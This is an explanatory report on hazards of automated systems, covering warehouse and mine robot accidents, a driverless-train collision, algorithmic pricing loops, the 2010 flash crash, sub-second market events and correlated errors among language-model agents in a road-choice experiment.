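Reporting habits could affect all these figures, especially for minor injuries, because a sore back is more likely to go unrecorded than a broken leg. Amazon told senators that it began recording every injury in 2016, however slight. But Kathleen Fagan, a physician who inspected Amazon warehouses for the federal safety regulator, found workers still being discouraged from reporting injuries in 2017. Amazon also said Reveal had mischaracterised its safety metric, according to Carrier Management (2020).

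The evidence about pace is more direct. Reveal reported that Amazon expected pickers to handle about 100 items an hour at traditional warehouses and up to 400 at robotic ones. In 2021 Amazon began an internal study, Project Elderwand, of workers who pick from robotic shelves. The study found that back injuries become more likely as the number of picks rises and set an upper limit of 1,940 repetitive movements in a 10-hour shift, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. The Star's *Amazon disregarded internal warnings on injuries, US Senate investigation claims* (2024) puts this at about 216 items an hour, which matches the limit if workers pick for nine hours of the shift. A target of 400 would be nearly double that rate.

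The majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), under Bernie Sanders, made the project's findings public in *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) and accused Amazon of declining to adopt the limit. Amazon called the report factually wrong and pointed to a Washington state judge who had rejected a regulator's claim that the company required an unsafe pace. It also said that its deliveries had become faster over five years while injury rates fell. That is weak evidence about picking, because deliveries can speed up without anyone picking faster, for example if goods are stored closer to customers.

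The fence around the robots protects people from being hit but doesn't affect how fast they must work, so the pace can still injure them even when the fence works perfectly. Managers set that pace. Reveal describes an Amazon pilot that moved workers between tasks during the day and reduced injuries, but half of the pilot sites suspended it for Prime Week.

Strain injuries also occur around robots outside Amazon. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. About a fifth were for overexertion and similar injuries, which include muscle strains from loading parts into a robot. Of all the claims, 85% were fairly minor, involving only medical care and at most a week off work.

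### Shared ground

At many mines, driverless trucks use the same roads as vehicles with people in them. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night-shift collision at an open-pit mine between a driverless truck and a water cart with a driver. A control-room operator had directed the truck to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop to position it under an excavator's bucket.

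The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had put up signs or marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart did not know that the truck was about to turn across its path, and tried to swerve on realising. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h, or 11 metres per second, and could not respond in time. The driver had minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

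The water cart had a screen that showed the truck's planned path, but it could only help if the driver looked at it at the right moment, which is hard to expect of someone driving round a mine at night. The regulator also blamed how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system. A stronger safeguard would have been to keep the new turn unavailable to trucks until someone had confirmed that the signs were in place.

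Research at Curtin University has examined such incidents more broadly. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis, was the first study to evaluate driverless truck incidents at a mine. It compared the recorded causes with the experiences of people who worked around the trucks, and treated the incidents as losses of control with several contributing factors. It also describes changes that made the mine safer, so it is a study of how to use driverless trucks well rather than a case against them. *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (2022) examined 998 safety incidents involving driverless and manually driven trucks at a mine in Western Australia. *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023) used interviews with 25 mine employees to examine which tasks people still did and how they adapted to the automation.

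The overall numbers favour automation. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over four years that spanned the introduction of driverless trucks, according to the University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). This before-and-after comparison covers one mine and combines incidents of every kind, and other safety improvements may have contributed to the fall. Even so, the fall is so large that the remaining mixed traffic is unlikely to have cancelled out the benefit of removing truck drivers.

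Factory figures are less informative about whether sharing space is dangerous. In Ohio, about three quarters of robot-related claims involved robotic arms in what Suresh and colleagues classed as collaborative applications, where people and robots share a workspace. That category includes ordinary factory tasks such as assembly and welding, and the study doesn't include the hours people spent beside robots or outside cages. Yearly claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 accidents in US reports of severe injuries from 2015 to 2022, 54 with stationary robots and 23 with mobile ones, but we can't tell which type was more dangerous without knowing how many of each were in use.

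### When automatic operation stops

On the evening of 24 May 2021, two trains collided in a tunnel on the Kelana Jaya line, an automated light rail line in Kuala Lumpur. Train 40 was empty and heading south to a depot. At 8.21 pm it stopped near Kampung Baru station because its on-board controller had failed, according to New Straits Times (2021). The control centre sent a driver to take over. The driver should have continued south but drove north.

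Train 81, with 213 passengers, was waiting behind at KLCC station. The control centre had placed a manual reservation on the track to keep the train there, according to the car-news site WapCar. After about ten minutes, the centre let train 81 leave for Kampung Baru. The trains collided at 8.33 pm, and more than 60 passengers were seriously injured.

Malaysia's transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, presented the official investigation's findings on 10 June. He said that the control centre had cleared train 81 without accurate confirmation that train 40 was back in automatic mode (Malay Mail, 2021). The driver had also failed to report the numbers of the track sections that train 40 was passing through (Free Malaysia Today, *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash*, 2021). According to the minister's summary, the causes were technical problems and a failure of communication between the driver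 and the control centre (MalaysiaNow, 2021).

In normal operation, an automated railway doesn't depend on anyone reporting where a train is. With train 40's controller out of action, the control centre needed the driver's reports, so the passengers' safety depended on communication between the two. A former head of the line's operator told Mohsen (2021) that a train under manual control may travel at no more than 20 km/h, and that the control room must make sure other trains slow down. The speed limit applies only to the manually driven train, so it offers little protection if the control room sends another train towards it.

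This accident also shows a limit of the safety proofs used for some driverless lines. When a person takes over a broken train, the permitted actions change, and some of the proofs' assumptions may no longer hold. The recovery procedure therefore needs its own safety case. UITP's figure for deaths on fully automated metros is a poor guide to accidents like this because it excludes injuries.

Similar problems occur in mines when a driverless truck loses its connection. Stopping is the safe response while the network is down, but it also means that people have to go to the truck. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* describes the failure of a communications trailer at a mine in Western Australia. Two trucks stopped as designed, and the mine sent operators to recover them by hand. The trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board.

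At a coal mine in Queensland, an excavator operator left the cab during a communications failure. The connection came back while the operator was returning, and a driverless truck reversed into the excavator. Nobody was hurt. The state inspectorate told mines to review how they restart after an outage, according to Australia's Mining Monthly. In both mines, people had approached a stationary machine that could still move by itself.

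Industrial robots have killed people in the same way. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths by searching official descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot". In 32 of them, the robot struck or crushed the person while moving under its own power. Maintenance was mentioned in 24. Of the 17 maintenance deaths whose task was described, 12 happened while somebody was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. One worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted.

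Maintenance appeared in 42% of cases up to 2004 and 73% afterwards. Some of that increase may come from better records, since the descriptions became longer in 2011. Maintenance would also account for a high share of deaths if fences work, because when people stay out during normal operation, most of the remaining deaths will happen when they go in. The figures show where protection is still needed, but they do not measure the risk per hour of maintenance.

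Korean data on non-fatal accidents are similar. In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) examined 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounted for 43%, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was operating, during abnormal jobs such as removing a foreign object without stopping the machine properly. Lee, Shin and Lim traced 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour. That label can hide a design problem, because workers will be tempted to skip a shutdown if it takes much longer than removing the object.

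### Different expectations

In the collisions and maintenance accidents, people and machines were acting on different information about what would happen next. The mine's control system contained a turn that the water-cart driver did not know about. In Kuala Lumpur, the control centre cleared one train without knowing what the driver of the other was doing. A technician may think a motionless robot is off when it is waiting for a sensor to clear. Such accidents can happen even when the machine follows its rules, and better obstacle detection would help only if it gave the machine enough time to stop.

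The warehouse injuries fit this pattern less well. A picker knows the robot will bring another shelf. The problem is that the system can deliver shelves faster than a person can safely empty them, so giving the picker more information about the robots would not fix it.

For accidents involving movement, the safest arrangements depend least on people noticing or remembering something. Amazon's technicians wear vests that stop nearby robots by radio signal, and GeekWire saw a green light on one vest confirming that the robots had stopped. The vest is better than a screen showing where the robots are going because it stops them and lets the technician check that it worked.

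Safety also depends on what the robot does if the signal fails. A robot that stops only when it receives a signal could keep moving if a vest is faulty, whereas one that needs permission to move, as on Ocado's grid and under the British rules for unattended trains, would stop. For a person about to reach inside a machine, Layne recommends going further and shutting off the power completely, with a lock to prevent anyone from turning it back on. The lock also stops a colleague in a distant control room from restoring power in the belief that the repair is finished.

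## Feedback loops faster than people can intervene

When programs respond to each other's outputs, a small error can grow with every round, and a person's chance of stopping it depends on how many rounds pass before anyone looks. By contrast, locking off a robot's power works because the technician knows where the danger is and decides when to go near it.

### The $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but two sellers were offering new copies for well over a million dollars each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen watched the prices rise every day until he could work out the rules behind them.

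Once a day, the seller profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. He suspected that bordeebook had no copy and charged enough to cover buying one if an order came in. Each rule makes some sense by itself.

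Together they form a loop. If bordeebook's price is *b*, profnath moves to 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*b*, or about 1.2684*b*. Each day therefore adds nearly 27%, and after *n* days the price is

*b*ₙ = *b*₀ × 1.2684ⁿ.

At this rate the price doubles about every three days. With multipliers *r* and *s*, the price after *n* rounds is (*rs*)ⁿ times the starting price, so it grows exponentially if *rs* is greater than 1 and shrinks towards zero if *rs* is less than 1. To stop the growth, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21%. The price would then have fallen towards zero, because neither rule depended on what the book was worth.

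Eisen's figures fit the formula closely. He saw bordeebook's price reach $3,536,675.57, and after eight more rounds it peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97.

Both pricing programs followed fixed rules, and the episode was harmless as far as anyone knows, since no shopper had to pay $23 million for the book. A climb from $100 to the peak takes about 52 rounds. At one round a day, that is more than seven weeks, long enough for someone at either company to look at the listing. At ten rounds a second, it would take about five seconds. A maximum price in either program would have worked at both speeds, but a person checking the listings could have helped only at the slower one.

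### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known fast loop occurred a year earlier, during the flash crash in the US stock market. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), jointly wrote the official report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited version of the report's summary. Much of the activity in the crash took place in the E-mini, an all-electronic futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was worth about $50,000.

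Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2.30 pm in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, leaving much less money to absorb a big sale.

At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and the whole sale took about 20 minutes. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, but had then combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

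High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell continually but hold very little at any moment, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold around 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 p.m. During those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of all trading. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, even though much of that volume came from traders who did not intend to keep what they bought. The price fell about 3% in four minutes.

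Under such a rule, the program's own sales can lead it to sell more. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *x* contracts of trading within a minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. The program then sells another 0.09*x* contracts. If *x* is above about 11, 0.09*x* exceeds 1 and each minute's selling causes more selling in the next, just as the book's price rose when the product of the two multipliers was above 1. If *x* is lower, resales still speed up the selling, but only to a limit. A runaway loop isn't needed to explain what happened next, because buyers were disappearing at the same time.

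In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price dropped another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute until the exchange reopened the market with an auction. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, argued that other markets should have similar pauses.

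The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2.51, at more than twice its earlier pace, while the price was rising. The crash therefore took a shortage of buyers as well as heavy selling, and the pause gave buyers time to return. It's hard to tell from one crash how much of the recovery came from the pause, but the timing is good evidence that it helped.

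### People stepped in, and individual shares collapsed

The trouble continued after the E-mini recovered. At about 2.45, many firms' trading programs in individual shares paused automatically because prices had moved too far. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real, whether exchanges would later cancel the trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about yet. Many firms reduced their offers or withdrew completely. Others went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could only keep up with some of their usual shares.

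Each firm had a sensible reason to stop. But when many stopped together, some shares had almost no buyers left. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and some shares sold for a penny. A few buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share. Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2.40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary retail customers, including people who had set their shares to sell automatically if the price fell below a certain level.

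Most prices were back to normal by about 3 pm, once people had checked their data and systems. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. The Dow Jones index, which had been down almost 1,000 points, closed 348 points lower.

This part of the crash suggests that a person in charge can't always make a fast system safe by switching it off. The programs stopped and people took over, but the market still needed buyers, and a firm that turned off its program was no longer buying. Losing buyers can make a falling market worse, whereas stopping a robot in a warehouse usually makes its surroundings safer.

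### The fast traders did what they usually did

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined E-mini trades from more than 15,000 accounts on 6 May and the three days before. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little. They classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest, an average of 189 a day before the crash, as market makers. Then they tested, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price.

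The researchers found no significant change in the high-frequency traders' trading pattern as prices fell during the crash, though the market makers' pattern did change. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy.

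These figures suggest that the fast programs didn't malfunction. They normally bought a little and sold it again quickly, which works well when another buyer is about to arrive. On 6 May, sellers were offering far more than the programs would ever hold. Testing one of these programs for faults could easily have missed the problem, because its usual behaviour only became dangerous when long-term buyers were scarce.

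A statistical test that finds no change can miss a small one, and a single crash provides only a few minutes of data. The study also isn't a fully independent check on the official report, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of the study. Accounts of the fund's orders also differ. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the data company Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders designed to execute immediately, while the researchers Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half were market orders, which accept the best price available.

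The flash crash happened in an only partly closed environment. A company decided to sell and chose a program that ignored price. People were also trading throughout, and the 16 high-frequency accounts made up only about 29% of E-mini volume that day. The 14 seconds of hot-potato trading were much closer to a closed environment. Trades between programs made up about half of the total, and a person watching could have done very little before it was over.

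### Crashes lasting less than a second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched for much shorter crashes and spikes in US share prices recorded to the millisecond between 2006 and 2011. They counted an event if a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these ultrafast extreme events, which is more than ten per trading day across all the shares. One crash and one spike shown in the paper each lasted 25 milliseconds.

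A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that a king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need about a second to notice something and physically react. Johnson and colleagues found that the pattern of crashes and spikes changed at around these durations. The sizes of events lasting more than a second closely followed a power law, in which doubling the size of an event makes it rarer by a fixed factor. The power law no longer fit well when they included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. Short events were also much more common, with about ten times as many lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasting 900 to 1,000.

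They read this as a switch between two phases of the market. People and machines both influence prices over periods longer than about a second, but only machines do over shorter periods because people can't respond in time. They suggested that crashes changed character at a shorter duration than spikes because most investors own shares and so react as fast as they can to a fall.

Johnson and colleagues also offered a model of why an all-machine phase would be less stable. In it, *N* traders watch the last *m* price moves and choose among 2^(*m*+1) different strategies for responding to them. If there are more strategies than traders, few traders use the same one, and their orders tend to cancel out. If there are fewer, traders crowd into the same strategies and buy or sell together.

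For example, 1,000 traders who look at the last 12 moves have 8,192 strategies to choose from, and the model's formula gives a typical price swing of about 30 units. If they look at only the last five moves, they have 64 strategies, and the typical swing is between about 72 and 102 units. Doubling the number of traders doubles the swings in this second, crowded market, but increases them by a factor of about 1.4 at most in an uncrowded one.

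The model links crowding to speed by assuming that very fast programs have to be simple and use little past information. That is plausible, but Johnson and colleagues did not measure how the programs worked. Their data recorded prices but not who was trading, so they inferred the all-machine phase from timing. The timing is good evidence that only machines could react within 650 milliseconds, but much weaker evidence that machines caused the move, because a person could place an order that sets off a crash and then have no time to respond to it.

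They also noticed that the ten companies whose shares had the most events were all financial institutions, and wondered whether these tiny "fractures" were connected to the 2008 financial crisis. Bank shares were unusually volatile in those years for other reasons, so this is at most a lead for further research.

### Disagreement over the cause

Researchers still disagree about whether high-frequency programs cause these events, make them worse or just happen to be present. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, put more weight on liquidity, meaning how easily someone can trade without moving the price. An earlier study by their group found that 60% of the events in 2007 and 2008 began with a single market order that had a large effect on the price but did not necessarily involve many shares. If few people are offering to buy, even a modest sale can push the price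 down a long way.

The 2025 study extended this work to 100 heavily traded US shares in 2014 and 100 in 2021, with 81 in both groups. It used almost the same definition of an event as Johnson and colleagues. The gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began, a sign that offers were already becoming scarce. The biggest jumps tended to follow small amounts of trading. Events were most common just after the main trading session opened at 9.30 am and just after it closed at 4 pm, when the supply of offers is growing or shrinking.

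Henrichs and colleagues counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. These totals are a poor measure of any long-term trend because they cover different sets of shares and the 2021 data include an unusual week. Of the 2021 events, 444 occurred in American Airlines shares on 28 January during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on a fall had to buy shares as the price rose, which pushed it up further.

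The similarities between years are more informative. The events formed in much the same way in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, even though trading had moved from a mixture of people and machines to almost entirely machines, with algorithms accounting for 92% of US share volume by 2019. This counts against the idea that a growing share of machines caused a new kind of crash. Henrichs and colleagues point out that anyone can cancel an offer or place a large order, so it may not matter much whether the trader is a person, a high-frequency program or a slower one.

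Their results don't refute the idea of an all-machine phase, though. Events lasting a fraction of a second were already too fast for people in 2007, so if only machines had been reacting all along, one would expect a similar pattern in later years. The 2025 study also lacked full records of the offers in the market, which would help to show who withdrew and when. Both accounts can be true if thin trading lets a price jump and the jump happens too fast for people to step in.

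The two studies differ more clearly on recovery. Johnson and colleagues illustrated their work with prices that bounced back almost at once. Henrichs and colleagues found that most prices were still near their extreme right after the event, and only a few recovered after a single trade. Whether a price would recover almost fully or only in part was usually settled within the next 50 to 100 trades. The name "mini flash crash" is slightly misleading for many of these events, because a flash crash mostly reverses.

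### Testing the switch in a laboratory

Unlike market records, an experiment can show what would have happened if the same programs had been slower. Experiments that mix people and trading programs go back at least to 2001, when researchers at IBM found that programs consistently made more profit than people. Few others followed over the next decade, according to *Exploring the “robot phase transition” in experimental human-algorithmic markets* (Cartlidge and Cliff, 2012), a review for the British government's Foresight project. One series of studies in that period found that people traded differently when they knew programs were present.

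Cartlidge and Cliff set out to test the switch that Johnson and colleagues had proposed. Their conference paper, *Evidencing the “Robot Phase Transition” in Human-agent Experimental Financial Markets*, describes 24 ten-minute markets on a simulated exchange. They analysed 23 of these after one participant's screen crashed. Each market had six students and six programs, with three buyers and three sellers in each group. Each student was matched with a program that received the same orders to fill at the same time. The students earned £25 each, and the two who made the most profit won iPads.

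The programs used an algorithm called Adaptive-Aggressive, which learns from recent prices how hard to push for a trade but is much simpler than a language-model agent. Cartlidge and Cliff varied how long the programs paused between actions, from a tenth of a second to ten seconds, and measured the proportion of trades between two people or between two programs. If trading partners were random, this proportion would be about half.

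| Programs' sleep time | Trades between traders of the same kind | Trades between a person and a program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 seconds | 53.5% | 46.5% |
| 1 second | 54.2% | 45.8% |
| 0.1 seconds | 58.5% | 41.5% |

Only the fastest programs produced a result clearly above 50%. Separation increased gradually as the programs got faster, whereas Johnson and colleagues had described an abrupt change. Even at the fastest setting, over 40% of trades were between a person and a program, so the market was far from all-machine.

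The slower programs may have acted more quickly than their sleep times suggest, because a new order or trade also woke them up. The effect of speed might have been bigger if they had been truly slow. Each setting had only five or six markets, and Cartlidge and Cliff called the evidence tentative and asked others to replicate it. They had particular reason to be careful, because while preparing these experiments they found a bug in their trading program that had affected the results of two of their earlier papers.

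The experiment also tested only half of the theory. It measured whether people and machines began to trade separately, but it couldn't produce the crashes that are supposed to follow, because each trader could only buy or only sell and the experimenters tightly controlled the orders and price limits. In this simple market, faster programs made trading somewhat more separate, but prices settled to within about 1% of their theoretical level at every speed.

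Later laboratory markets let people deploy their own trading robots, and some flash crashes occurred early on. Letting people decide when to use a robot was evidently not enough to prevent them. This fits what happened in 2010, when people at the mutual fund made their choice before the trouble began and that choice had little influence on it once the program was running.

### How speed closes a market

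Suppose someone offers a contract at a good price, and a person and a program both try to buy it. The person needs about a second to notice and respond. The program needs a tenth of a second, so it gets the contract every time. No rule keeps the person out, but the person can only get the offers that programs didn't take.

In the E-mini data, high-frequency traders normally accounted for about 34% of the buying that accepted a seller's current price, but their share was about 58% in the last 100 contracts before the price rose. The pattern was similar when prices fell. These results are what one would expect if faster traders kept acting before slower ones could, although Kirilenko and colleagues identified high-frequency traders by how often they traded and didn't measure their reaction times.

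A market closed in this way differs from a driverless metro in two important ways. The metro's designers decided to keep people off the track and listed the conditions for running trains safely, but nobody drew up such a list for the E-mini and the thousands of shares connected to it. People also still had money in the market, though they could no longer take part in decisions made within a fraction of a second. The retail customers whose shares sold at absurd prices in 2010 had given their instructions in advance and had no chance to reconsider.

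The separation is also temporary and partial. A market can be all-machine for half a second and mixed over the next minute, when people cancel orders, turn programs off or come back to buy. A market that counts as mixed over a whole day can therefore be all-machine while a feedback loop is running.

None of the programs in these cases was a language-model agent, and such agents usually take much longer than a few milliseconds to respond. But their speed matters only relative to that of the people meant to supervise them. Two agents can exchange twenty messages while their owners are in a meeting, with nobody checking any of them. Whether their errors would grow, as the book's price did, or shrink depends on how each agent responds to the other, which can't be determined from trading data.

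Firms have strong reasons to keep getting faster. When Johnson and colleagues were writing, one company was laying a transatlantic cable to save 5 milliseconds, and another was launching a chip that could prepare a trade in 740 billionths of a second. If enough firms get faster just to beat their rivals, a mixed market becomes a closed one during each burst of trading, even though nobody decided to keep people out.

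## Similar agents making the same choice

In a correlated failure, many agents make the same mistake at once because they are built or informed alike. Such a failure can be slow, with the agents repeating the mistake for weeks in full view of everyone. Most of the evidence here comes from language-model agents, apart from a simulation of automated financial advice whose agents follow fixed rules.

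### Why copies don't cancel out one another's errors

When many agents estimate the same quantity and their errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, so averaging them removes most of the error. Copies of one model tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their estimates removes less of the error.

The correlation ρ between two agents' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum of the errors has *N* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each agent paired with each of the others. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average:

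σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*].

Adding agents shrinks only the second term. With 50 agents and ρ = 0, the variance is σ²/50, or 2% of a single agent's. With ρ = 0.5, it is σ²(0.5 + 0.01), or 51%, and even with a million agents it would be about 50%. *N* correlated agents give the same variance as *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] independent ones, so 50 agents with ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent agents.

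People who read the same news also make correlated errors, so the comparison between closed and mixed environments depends on how large the correlation ρ is in each.

### How alike language models are

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ, the correlation between agents' errors, for small open models answering questions about common misconceptions. The average was 0.68 for two copies of the same model and 0.40 for two different models. At 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. When copies bet against one another in a simulated market, the market was no more accurate than a single agent, and raising the number of copies from 5 to 40 made no difference.

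Some of the similarity came from preference optimisation, a training stage that steers a model towards answers that raters prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to keep it.

More capable models may also resemble one another more. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade that a gap between price and true value could explain. The rest of the trade was more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company did not predict how alike they were. This is compatible with the lower correlation that Begin and colleagues found between different models, because replacing a copy with another model can help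 a good deal even if it matters little which company made it. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, a small sample.

Similar agents magnify the effect of whatever they are told, so their agreement can also be useful when the information is right. When Ross and colleagues replaced random traders in a simulated market with language-model agents, prices followed the true value more closely. But when every agent read the same false commentary, prices ended up five to seven times further from the true value than in a market of random traders alone.

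A high correlation doesn't by itself show that models are unusually alike. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that this judgment depends on how much correlation one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. For instance, some questions are harder than others, so even models with nothing in common would often miss the same ones.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people on questions that asked for answers such as the name of a city. When two players were rewarded only if their answers differed, copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 8% for different models and 4% for people. When players were rewarded for matching, copies matched 72% of the time and people 31%. Similarity therefore helps agents that need a common convention, such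 as which side of the road to drive on, but becomes a problem when they need to make different choices.

### One warning and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, compared all-agent, all-human and mixed groups in the same game. *N* commuters choose between two identical roads every morning. If *n* of them choose a road, it takes

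20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

An even split therefore takes everyone 60 minutes. If nearly everyone chooses one road, that road takes almost 100 minutes while the other takes little more than 20.

The main all-agent groups had 50 drivers, all running on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode turned off. Each agent knew the rules and its own last five journeys, and it could not talk to the others. Each group received one of four daily messages, with ten runs of 60 days for each:

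| Daily message | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|
| No traffic report | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 69% | 71 minutes |
| A tip naming the road that was less crowded | 54% | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, plus a warning | 4% | 95 minutes |

The one-sentence warning told the agents that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch", which might congest the recommended road. This led almost all the agents to stay off that road, which remained nearly empty, so the next day's message recommended it again.

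Without any report, nearly all the agents moved to whichever road had been faster, found it full, and moved back together the next day. They never stopped switching, and travel was almost as slow as under the warning, when agents hardly switched at all.

Any agent on the crowded road could have shortened its trip considerably by switching roads, even if no other agent switched. With 47 drivers on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. A driver who switched would be the fourth on the other road, which would then take 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Yet only 7% of agents changed roads on an average day. The researchers continued all ten runs to day 100, and the crowding persisted in every run.

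The agents had evidence that the warning was wrong, since their own journeys were slow day after day. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average journey only slightly, from 95 to 86 minutes. In one run that the researchers examined, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The agents may not have chosen for the reasons they gave, but those reasons fit the pattern.

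Similarity alone was not enough to cause the jam, because the same 50 agents did well when they received only the tip, which happened to divide them almost evenly. A designer who tested only that message would have concluded that the group was safe.

### People in the same game

Twelve groups of 20 people played for 40 days, with a bonus for shorter journeys. Six groups saw the previous day's travel times and averaged 62.0 minutes, while the six that saw the tip with the warning averaged 61.8. Both sets stayed near balance. All-agent groups of the same size took 73 minutes when shown the travel times and 96 when shown the tip with the warning.

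People stayed balanced while responding to the warning in different ways. Of the 119 who answered when asked how they usually responded to it, 38 said they took the road that looked faster, and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. People who often followed the tip in the first half of the game tended to do so in the second. In contrast, 98 out of 100 agents followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days that counted.

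The researchers then mixed people and agents in 24 groups of 20 and gave every group the tip and the warning. The table includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents | People | Whole group's average | People's average | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 61.8 minutes | 61.8 minutes | – |
| 5 | 15 | 61.3 minutes | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 61.9 minutes | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes |
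| 15 | 5 | 71.0 minutes | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes |
| 20 | 0 | 96 minutes | – | 96 minutes |

The imbalance between the roads grew with the share of agents, mostly once agents outnumbered people. The busier road's share averaged 7 percentage points above half with 5 agents, 9 points with 10, and 26 points with 15.

In the last mixed group, if all 15 agents take one road and all 5 people take the other, the agents' journey lasts 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people's lasts 40. The measured averages were 80 and 44. The people had done nearly all they could to balance the roads, but there were too few of them.

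The group average of 71 minutes looks good next to 96, but the agents' journeys were almost twice as long as the people's. If the agents had been running errands for clients, the clients would have done better to go themselves. However, the game assigned these journey times to imaginary commuters, so it doesn't show that real clients would lose out this way.

The jam also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both became more likely to avoid the recommended road after the warning, but neither locked onto one road, and their journeys lengthened by only about 3 and 5 minutes. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini also prevented the lock-in, and journeys under the warning averaged 70 and 75 minutes at two levels of effort. But reasoning does not reliably prevent lock-in. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, locked onto one road at its default reasoning setting even when given only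 the tip. Every prompt also told the agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to try to outguess one another.

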